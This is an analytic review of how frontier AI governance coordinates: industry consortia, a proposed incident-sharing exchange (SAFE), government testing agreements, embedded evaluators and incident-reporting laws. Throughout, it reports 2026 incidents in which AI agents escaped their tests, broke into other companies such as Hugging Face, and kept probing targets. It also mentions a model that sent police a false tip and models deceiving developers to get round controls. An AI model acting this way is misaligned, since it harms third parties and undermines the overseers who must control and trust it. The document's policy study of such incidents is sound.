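# Formal and Informal Coordination in the Governance of Frontier AI

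## The actors, and what makes coordination formal or informal

Governing frontier AI means making and applying rules for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No single authority does this. Companies, government institutes, regulators, independent testers and academics each have some of the necessary knowledge or power, so they have to coordinate. They warn one another when a system misbehaves and try to agree on what developers should do about it. They do this partly through formal bodies, which have members and mandates and keep minutes, and partly through informal contact between people who know each other.

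Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described the international part of this field as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements without a central institution or a hierarchy. They wrote that it leaned towards soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and declarations that shape conduct without the force of a treaty or a domestic statute. Some of their account is out of date, since the European Union was then still negotiating its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. But no global regulator has appeared since, and the actors still have to organise coordination among themselves.

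### The actors

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. There are few of them, and they hold most of the evidence when something goes wrong, because the logs and unreleased models are stored on their own computers.

Governments have set up institutes to test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The two most relevant here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These institutes measure and advise, while regulators hold the legal power to compel companies. For instance, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair business practices.

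Outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, run their own tests and sometimes investigate incidents, but they depend on the access developers grant them. Academic researchers study the models and propose rules. People also move between universities, companies and government institutes, and they keep their contacts when they move.

The actors also include organisations affected by incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authority, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. The affected organisation may have had no previous part in AI governance, though Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, was already a well-known host of AI models. Nobody can know in advance which organisation will be affected next, so a scheme that sends warnings only to its members may not reach it.

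These organisations and people, and the ties between them, form a governance network. A tie is a recorded relation between two actors, such as shared membership or regular contact. Some scholars use the term "governance network" more narrowly. *The Relationship between Governance Networks and Social Networks* (Ramia, Patulny and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a formal network of formal actors, though it notes that the networking inside it is both formal and informal, and that researchers understand the informal side less well. The wider definition suits frontier AI better because the narrow one would exclude two safety researchers at rival companies who compare notes every week, whether or not their contact mattered.

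### A scale of formality

A formal body is a standing arrangement with named members, a written mandate and set procedures. Informal contact is communication that no charter, contract or law requires or structures. The medium makes no difference. A developer's phone call to a government office is formal contact if a contract requires it within a day of an incident. Two consortium board members who write to each other privately between meetings are in informal contact, even though both sit on a formal body.

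There is a good deal of middle ground between these two, which political scientists have mapped for organisations of states. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) compare two ideal types in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*. The formal type has a treaty, at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or something like it. The informal type has a shared expectation about its purpose, a group of member states and regular meetings, but no independent secretariat. They see no sharp line between the two, because the strength of the founding commitment and the amount of organisation both vary by degree. The G8 had no treaty, yet its summits followed an elaborate routine. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors agree on common standards, acquired a permanent secretariat, but its conclusions still had no legal force.

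The same questions (what commits the parties, who belongs, who does the work) place five arrangements in frontier AI on one scale, from the most formal to the least:

| Arrangement | What commits the parties | Who belongs | Staff and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Law, with penalties | Everyone the law covers, willing or not | A public authority enforces it |
| Chartered consortium | A charter that members accept | Organisations that the consortium admits | Usually a board, staff and minutes |
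| Bilateral memorandum | A signed text, often without legal force | Two parties | No joint staff; each side has its own contact person |
| Unchartered working group | A shared expectation about purpose | Whoever keeps coming | A convenor, perhaps an agenda |
| Phone call between acquaintances | Goodwill | Two people | None, and often no record |

The AI Act is a statute. The Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded in 2023, is a chartered consortium, and the US institute signed bilateral memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a memorandum can spell out duties more exactly than a charter. Vabulas and Snidal also hesitate to rank arrangements strictly, since formality has several dimensions. Still, arrangements lower in the table depend more on particular people. A statute outlasts the officials who drafted it, but coordination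 by phone call between two acquaintances ends when one changes jobs and the other doesn't know the successor.

Whether an arrangement is formal is also separate from whether it is public or private, which Tallberg and colleagues treat as its own dimension. Companies can run a formal consortium, and two civil servants can settle a matter informally over lunch. Informal arrangements need not be trivial or unwritten. Lipson (1991), writing about agreements between states, counts both simple oral deals and detailed executive agreements as informal.

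### Four tasks

Coordination covers several jobs, and a channel may be good at one and useless for another.

- **Notifying others.** A developer tells a hosting company that an AI agent has got into its servers.
- **Explaining what happened.** The developer's engineers and an outside evaluator go through the agent's logs and work out what it did, and in what order.
- **Setting common rules.** Several developers agree to run the same test for hacking ability before they release a model.
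- **Acting together.** A developer, a hosting company and a government agency shut down the same stolen accounts on the same afternoon.

Every channel, from a statute to a phone call, can be judged by how well it supports four tasks: warning, explaining, setting common rules and acting jointly. A warning can be two sentences long but has to reach the right person quickly. An explanation can take weeks, and it is of little use if the people who know the details withhold them. Common rules need wide membership and some reason to expect that the others will comply. Joint action needs someone who can get several organisations to act at once.

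### Three ways of governing a network

Once several organisations want to do any of this regularly, somebody has to run the arrangement. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three ways of doing so. The paper is about networks of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own goals. That description fits a developers' consortium but not the whole governance network around frontier AI, since a regulator and a company under investigation hardly share a goal.

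Under shared governance the members run the network themselves, each dealing with all the others, and no separate office exists. They may do it formally, through regular meetings of appointed representatives, or informally, through the loose efforts of whoever has a stake. This requires dense trust. Trust here means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects well of the other side, and it is dense when many members trust many others; a few close pairs won't do. It also requires small numbers. Borrowing from research on small groups, Provan and Kenis suggest fewer than six to eight organisations. The reason is partly arithmetic: *n* members make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six members have 15 relationships to look after, eight have 28 and twenty have 190. (Provan and Kenis call this growth exponential. It is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

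A lead organisation is a member of a network that makes the main decisions and handles the administration for everyone. It becomes a broker, meaning that the other members must go through it to reach each other. A government institute that tests models and is at the centre of the developers' cooperation would be an example. Members don't need to trust each other much, as long as each trusts the leader, and the arrangement can work for a moderate number of members who agree only moderately on their goals. However, the leader may put its own needs ahead of the other members' needs, which reduces their commitment.

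The third form is a separate administrative organisation, which members or a government set up only to govern the network. It may be one coordinator or an office with a director, staff and a board. It can handle the largest memberships and hire for skills that individual members lack, such as monitoring quality or settling disputes. It needs more trust among the members than a lead organisation does, because they have to oversee the administrators together.

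For frontier developers, these conditions favour different forms of governance. The developers are few enough for shared governance, but they are rivals, and Provan and Kenis point out that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to work together when competition makes them reluctant to share information. On trust, then, developers seem better suited to coordination through a broker.

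*Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article, which Kenis also co-wrote. Among the studies that described just one of the three forms, 50 concerned a separate administrative organisation, 35 a lead organisation and only 12 shared governance. Just six of the 184 examined all four conditions in the theory: trust, number of members, agreement on goals and the need for network-level skills. Support for the theory was patchy and was clearest for the separate administrative organisation. For lead organisations, one study partly confirmed the predictions and another partly contradicted them. The three forms are a useful vocabulary, and "six to eight" is best taken as a rule of thumb.

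### Two expectations, and what would decide between them

People who favour formal bodies expect them to provide reach, records and accountability. A duty to notify every member includes those whom the others dislike or have never met. Minutes and reports let outsiders check later who knew what and when. Breaking a public commitment also has consequences. Lipson argues that states use treaties to make their promises more credible, because a treaty puts their national reputation at stake. Provan and Kenis expect networks to be more stable when a lead organisation or a separate administrative body runs them than when members run them jointly.

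The case for informal contact rests on speed and candour. Lipson argues that states choose informal agreements to settle things quickly and quietly, and to leave room for changing them later. Something similar may hold inside a single partnership. In *Multistakeholder Initiatives and Sustainability*, a study of a German cocoa initiative, Schuster and Mossig (2024) assume that bargaining takes place in boards and general meetings, while telephone calls and private conversations soften positions and build trust. An AI developer might prefer a phone call because a written account of an incident can end up with a regulator, a court or a competitor. Lawyers will therefore want to read the account first, and an engineer who is still guessing at the cause may write nothing.

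Advocates of formal and informal coordination can each argue that the other's strengths are also weaknesses. Formal procedure takes time, and a report that lawyers have cleared may be accurate but leave out what the recipient most needed. Private contact excludes anyone without the right acquaintances. Ramia and colleagues list elitism and cartel-like behaviour among the problems of governance networks. Among competing companies, cartel-like behaviour is also a legal risk, and Vabulas and Snidal note that competition law may deter businesses from forming informal international groups at all.

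*The Supply of Informal International Governance*, by Manulak and Snidal, reports that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has risen only from 320 to 340. Governments evidently like the informal kind, but the counts don't show whether informal organisations warned anyone in time.

Particular incidents would provide better evidence. Dated messages would support the case for informal contact if they showed that a private call reached the right engineer hours before the official notice, and that the extra time limited the damage. So would a private explanation that proved correct and fuller than the official report. The case for formal bodies would be stronger if a warning reached an organisation that knew nobody at the developer, or if companies kept obeying a common rule after it had become expensive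 and its negotiators had left.

Formal bodies publish charters and minutes, whereas an informal call may be remembered only by the two people on it, who are more likely to mention it if it went well. The absence of a record is therefore weak evidence that nobody called, and a published mandate doesn't prove that anybody used it. Formal and informal channels also strengthen each other. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that repeated meetings between leaders build familiarity and trust that can matter in a later crisis, and engineers who sit on the same committee may get to know each other in much the same way. If one of them later calls the other at midnight about a runaway agent, the committee is partly why the call is fast and frank.

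## Industry consortia and partnerships

Staff of rival AI developers can meet on the committees of several consortia and partnerships. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large technology companies. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with charities and news organisations, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is only a proposal, which an alliance of technology companies put forward in August 2026. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in all three existing bodies, but of these companies only Microsoft belongs to the alliance behind SAFE. The same few companies therefore meet under several charters, which differ in what members may share and with whom.

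### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it in testimony to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit that brings leading developers together to advance safety and security. In Provan and Kenis's terms, it is a separate administrative organisation.

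Most of the Frontier Model Forum's publicly visible work consists of issue briefs, technical reports and comments on government plans. Its workstreams cover biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks. In early 2025, for instance, it issued one brief on thresholds in safety frameworks and another on how to report tests of biological risk. Companies can't compare their thresholds until they define the term the same way, so such briefs are a step towards common rules, but they don't oblige any company to adopt a threshold.

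The less visible part is an agreement on sharing information, which all the member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff had spent the preceding year with the companies' experts and lawyers, settling what the firms could tell each other and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary. To qualify, a piece of information has to fall into one of three categories:

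- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from).
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A firm might pass on who the attackers are, how they get in and what traces they leave.
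- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum can share qualifying information only with one another. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with non-members too, starting with other frontier developers.

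The protections for the sender are harder to establish. The Forum mentions legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and keeps the companies within antitrust law, but the full agreement isn't public. A commenter in the online thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that outsiders therefore can't tell how, or whether, anyone enforces it. The same commenter saw promise in private channels between developers, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share sensitive findings with other developers even if they would never approve publication. If so, the agreement could reduce the legal caution that makes people prefer a phone call to a written account.

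The Forum has given no figures on how much information its members share or how often. Its staff report that members have "successfully shared the covered information", from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and that this has helped the firms secure their models. Members have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, meaning requests that can serve harmless or dangerous ends, in biology and cybersecurity. This is the Forum's assessment of its own work. A yearly count of exchanges in each category would let outsiders judge for themselves and would reveal very little to an attacker.

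The 2025 announcement gives more detail on a few early briefings. The Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about several jailbreaking vulnerabilities that Anthropic had published and threat reports that OpenAI had published. The briefings put individual researchers in touch, which may have made it easier for them to contact each other directly afterwards. However, competitors would have learnt of the material anyway, because both companies were publishing it.

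The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is better suited to attacks on a model than to attacks by one. If a developer's own agent breaks into another company, the developer could tell the Forum's members about the agent's hacking skill, which counts as a capability of concern. But the company under attack needs a warning more urgently, and it probably isn't a member (Hugging Face isn't). In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) discussed voluntary sharing between developers and with governments, which it said may be informal and ongoing, and called for clearer protections for those who share. It distinguished this sharing from incident reporting, which usually runs one way, from a company to an authority and within a set time, and from incident response, in which a company's own teams and the affected parties contain the damage as it happens. The Forum's agreement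 covers the sharing of knowledge about risks, so a developer would need another channel to warn a victim.

#### Sharing on distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum in 2026 concerned adversarial distillation, which is at least as much a commercial problem as a safety problem. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, a competitor distills a model in violation of its owner's terms of service.

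In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying, identify those responsible and stop it. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the report of Google's and Anthropic's participation relies on unnamed sources. Unnamed sources also said the exchange remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust guidance allows. The claim that copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit has even weaker support, since it comes from one unnamed person describing an estimate by US officials.

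In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee. Google separately reported a rise in attempts to extract its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were evidently looking for the same kind of activity, so it is plausible that they shared information privately. But nobody has published a case in which one company's tip enabled another to block an offender.

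Even if the unnamed sources are right, the companies' cooperation against distillation is little evidence that they would share information about safety incidents. In fighting distillation, they have a common opponent outside the group, and each expects to lose money if the copying continues. But a developer whose agent has just broken into somebody's servers risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit by telling its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to others.

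Of the four tasks, the Forum is equipped for warning, but only among six firms and mainly about weaknesses and outside attackers. The pursuit of distillers comes closest to joint action, and the briefs contribute to common rules. The agreement isn't designed for explaining particular incidents, although the firms could use it to share what they learnt from them.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has a far more varied membership. Leibowicz (2025) recounts in *Regulating Reality* that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016, and that Apple joined a year later. It has since grown to more than 120 partners, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, and most are civil society organisations. Companies support it through charitable donations, public-benefit organisations pay no dues, and a growing share of its money comes from philanthropy.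 Some critics nevertheless find it too close to industry. Its mandate is the responsible development and use of AI, which it pursues by bringing partners together to write voluntary guidance.

Leibowicz studied two of the Partnership's projects on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or significantly altered. In one, the Partnership helped govern Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for algorithms that recognise such material. The other produced the Synthetic Media Framework, which offers voluntary guidance on consent, transparency and harmful uses to those who build the tools, make content with them or distribute the results. Eighteen institutions formally took part in at least one of the projects, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, as well as the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

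Leibowicz held hour-long interviews with 13 people from these institutions, seven of them from industry, and with ten policymakers from Europe and North America who hadn't taken part. She included the policymakers partly because they might be more critical. She had worked on both projects, which gave her a stake in the findings but, she thinks, also made people more open with her. Several others declined to be interviewed because of constraints from their employers, so the sample may lean towards organisations that are comfortable talking.

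The Partnership got competing companies, broadcasters and human rights groups to work on one set of guidance on synthetic media, a subject they understood in different ways. One policymaker told Leibowicz that synthetic media was tricky because "the policy question is multiple questions", and her interviewees raised copyright, privacy, free expression and elections, among other issues. The Partnership also took up the subject early, in 2018, five years before the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies to mark generated content.

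The guidance had less effect on the underlying problem, at least as the interviewees saw it. Leibowicz found that technical measures such as labels on AI-generated images give audiences only limited help in judging what they see. Whether a label works depends on whether people trust it, and cooperation among the organisations also depended on trust. In her review of the projects, she also noted that people can deceive and harass each other with ordinary editing software, and that genuine footage becomes harder to verify once audiences suspect AI everywhere. A rule that only AI companies follow leaves much of this unaddressed. The Framework is also voluntary, so its effect depends on how closely the companies follow it, which interviews with participants can't measure.

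These projects were almost entirely about setting common rules. A competition or a set of guidelines could not have warned a company that an AI agent was inside its servers. The projects did help participants explain a general problem to each other, which is easier than explaining an incident because no participant is to blame for a general problem. Unlike a developers' group such as the Forum, the Partnership also includes people affected by the technology, such as journalists who have to decide on deadline whether a video is real.

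### The NIST consortium

The US government also worked on synthetic content, through one of five working groups at its AI Safety Institute. The institute has since become CAISI, and the consortium that NIST founded alongside it has also changed its name and purpose.

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023. It began work in 2024 with about 200 members and had about 280 by the spring of 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including the promotion of American AI technology. The name may change again. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",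 and that NIST is already adapting its language. By mid-October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Members come from many sectors. MeriTalk mentions state and local governments, non-profits and large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. NIST's published list also includes Boeing, Citigroup, the tractor maker Deere & Company and Carnegie Mellon University. To join, an organisation submits a letter describing its technical abilities. NIST selects from the complete letters in order of arrival and signs a cooperative research and development agreement with each new member. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

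The consortium has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", preliminary versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems. Its members make each draft as thorough as they can, then hand it to the private-sector bodies that issue standards. Another group prepares templates for documenting models and datasets, and others work on evaluation methods, on assessing AI's risks and impacts, and on faults in language models that matter to intelligence analysts. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the consortium's earlier period, in which members share insights on how to measure those dangers. This work could contribute to common rules, and shared measurements would help people explain an incident afterwards, but none of the groups is responsible for passing on warnings or coordinating a response.

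It is unclear what the consortium has produced. FedScoop reported that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The Forum's record also has large gaps, but the missing information is not equally strong evidence of inactivity in both cases. It is stronger evidence when an organisation would probably have published the information if it had been active.

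Suppose, for illustration, that an idle organisation never publishes anything and that a given body is initially as likely to be idle as active. If an active body that shares confidential information would publish nothing nine times out of ten, its silence raises the odds that it is idle from even to only 10 to 9. If an active standards consortium would publish nothing one time in five, its silence raises those odds to 5 to 1. The Forum exchanges jailbreaks and threat data in confidence, so the lack of published detail is only weak evidence that it is inactive. The NIST consortium exists to help write standards for others to use, so two years without public records are stronger evidence of idleness, though not proof, because members may have done useful preparatory work that NIST never released.

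### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

No consortium seems to have made the incidents of 2026 public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* attributes public knowledge of them to independent research and to disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached. Consortium members may have warned each other privately. SAFE is an attempt to create a regular channel for such reports.

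The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip maker Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs the alliance. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a first draft on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which sets out rules for reporting attacks by AI agents.

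Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. An event counts if an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Certain near misses also count. Members would have to report an event regardless of intent, though a developer could offer as an explanation that its agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would also preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's traces and tool calls, and its permissions and credentials.

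Axios gives most of the deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the one for customers:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
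| 90 days | Give an update on what it has done to fix the problem |

If a developer discovered on a Monday morning that its agent had intruded into another organisation's systems, and every deadline ran from then, it would have to alert that organisation immediately, its own customers by Thursday morning if their data might be exposed, and SAFE by Friday. The duty to alert the affected organisation is the most urgent, but it is the only one without a fixed deadline. That may be sensible, since "as soon as possible" can mean within the hour, but it will be hard to show afterwards that a developer was late. The 30-day report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", which would give a nervous company grounds for delay.

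As proposed, SAFE would do more than the other bodies to notify those affected by incidents and explain what happened. Its members would have to warn whoever an incident affects first, whereas the Forum passes information to fellow members. They would also send their findings to a body that compares incidents, looks for recurring failures and recommends controls. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. The usual procedure for software flaws ends with a patch and an identifier, but he points out that there is nothing to patch when an agent uses access it should never have had. When an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, outsiders never hear about it.

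SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and guidance on handling incidents, a modest form of common rule-making. These would help organisations prepare to act together, but someone would still have to contact the right people during an emergency. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

SAFE's weak point is that it has no safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from penalties or lawsuits over what it voluntarily discloses. Its supporters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. That system is also voluntary and confidential, but the US aviation regulator waives penalties, under certain conditions, for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. SAFE's promoters are relying on cybersecurity firms' habit of regularly exchanging information on threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that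 there had been very little pushback. However, Nvidia started the alliance, and the habit developed around reports of attacks by other people, whereas a SAFE report would often describe the member's own failure.

SAFE still appears to be a draft. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and there has been no public sign since then that an exchange is receiving reports. The absence of incident reports therefore can't count against SAFE the way missing records count against the NIST consortium. The alliance is growing. On 9 October Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported more than 100 members and, according to Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Ten days later, GitLab's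 *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the software company had joined.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance in October. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was missing, Weatherford talked about the vetting queue without saying whether OpenAI had applied. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they don't oppose all of its aims. But SAFE's duties would bind only those who join, and the models that had broken out of their tests and into other companies' systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A member such as Hugging Face could still report an attack on itself, using the traces on its own servers. Investigators would also need the prompts and the agent's reasoning to find out why the attack happened, and those would remain with a developer that had no duties under SAFE. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and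 the Forum and could in principle pass information between them, but the Forum restricts what it shares to its own member firms.

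## Agreements and reporting duties between developers, governments and evaluators

Governments have two ways of getting information from developers that don't join voluntary schemes such as SAFE. Officials can persuade a developer to let them test its models, or legislators can require it to report incidents. Either way, the information passes between one developer and one authority, and other developers learn of it only if someone shares it.

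### Testing agreements

In August 2024, the US institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, but no power to delay a release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers with UK AISI, which also relies on voluntary access.

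Findings from these tests go first to the developer, which can repair a fault before attackers discover it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The public sometimes gets a report too. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published the results of their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so rival developers could also read them.

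Even that route is closed for now in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials said anonymously that an arrangement had begun for its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It may still be testing models and briefing their developers in private, but without publications, other companies learn nothing from a flaw it finds in one company's model.

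In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that extended the voluntary approach. Under the order, the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land attributes the delay in signing to objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

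A month may be enough to measure a finished model's hacking ability, but an agent can break out earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. To learn of such a breakout, the government would need either someone inside the company or a requirement that the company report it.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can follow a model through its development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

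It is unclear how much progress either company has made. Both chief executives were still promoting outside evaluation in November, but Broadband Breakfast noted that the companies could limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. The nearest fixed date is the end of 2026, by which both companies have separately promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor. That auditor might only check a company's controls from time to time, while an evaluator would sit with its engineers, so keeping one promise wouldn't necessarily fulfil the other.

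Evaluators whom the company can dismiss also have a reason to be tactful. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The article also reports that an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wants California to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that auditors no longer depend on the companies for work.

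How much embedded evaluators help coordination will depend on whom they are allowed to tell. An evaluator who sees an agent probing a third party's server could warn its owner within minutes if the contract with the developer allows it. If the contract allows reports only to the developer, the developer will be better able to explain its own incidents, but the rest of the governance network will receive no information from the evaluator.

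### What the law makes developers report

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has escaped containment. California and New York have their own laws. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes a reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply.

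| Law | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | Passing lessons to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No duty. The Office may pass reports to other parts of government and must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
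| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to brief developers; the office issues annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty, and confidentiality rules restrict what the AI Office may disclose |
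| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | As in the Act | As in the Act |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In California law, "catastrophic risk" means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, acting on its own in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

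Suppose that during a test an AI agent breaks into a small software company and copies its customer database. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million. The developer would probably have no duty to report this under California's SB 53, because the damage is far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic and the agent deceived the software company rather than its own developer. It would probably have no duty under the RAISE Act either, once that takes effect. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The EU AI Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. The Commission says in its guidelines that they count, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

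American and European duties therefore differ mainly in how they define the events that must be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, has clearly met the American states' standard. Illinois will add a third state law, SB 315, at the beginning of 2027. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition, so the shorter deadline will make little difference to events that fall outside that definition. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits of compliance, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

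Newsom's panel proposed cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding what developers must report. The expansion seems more important. Deadlines that run from discovery give developers no incentive to look for incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company noticed in late September and reported in early October. Anthropic could have comfortably met a 15-day deadline and still left the police uninformed for more than two months. A stricter duty would have to cover monitoring as well as reporting.

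### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive was at the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised four layers of oversight:

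1. Technical and operational controls, including monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks and measures to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

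None of these layers obliges a company to tell the government, a victim or a rival about an incident. The auditor reports its findings to the board of the company it examined. The Accord may contribute to common rules, since its signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after quite different examinations.

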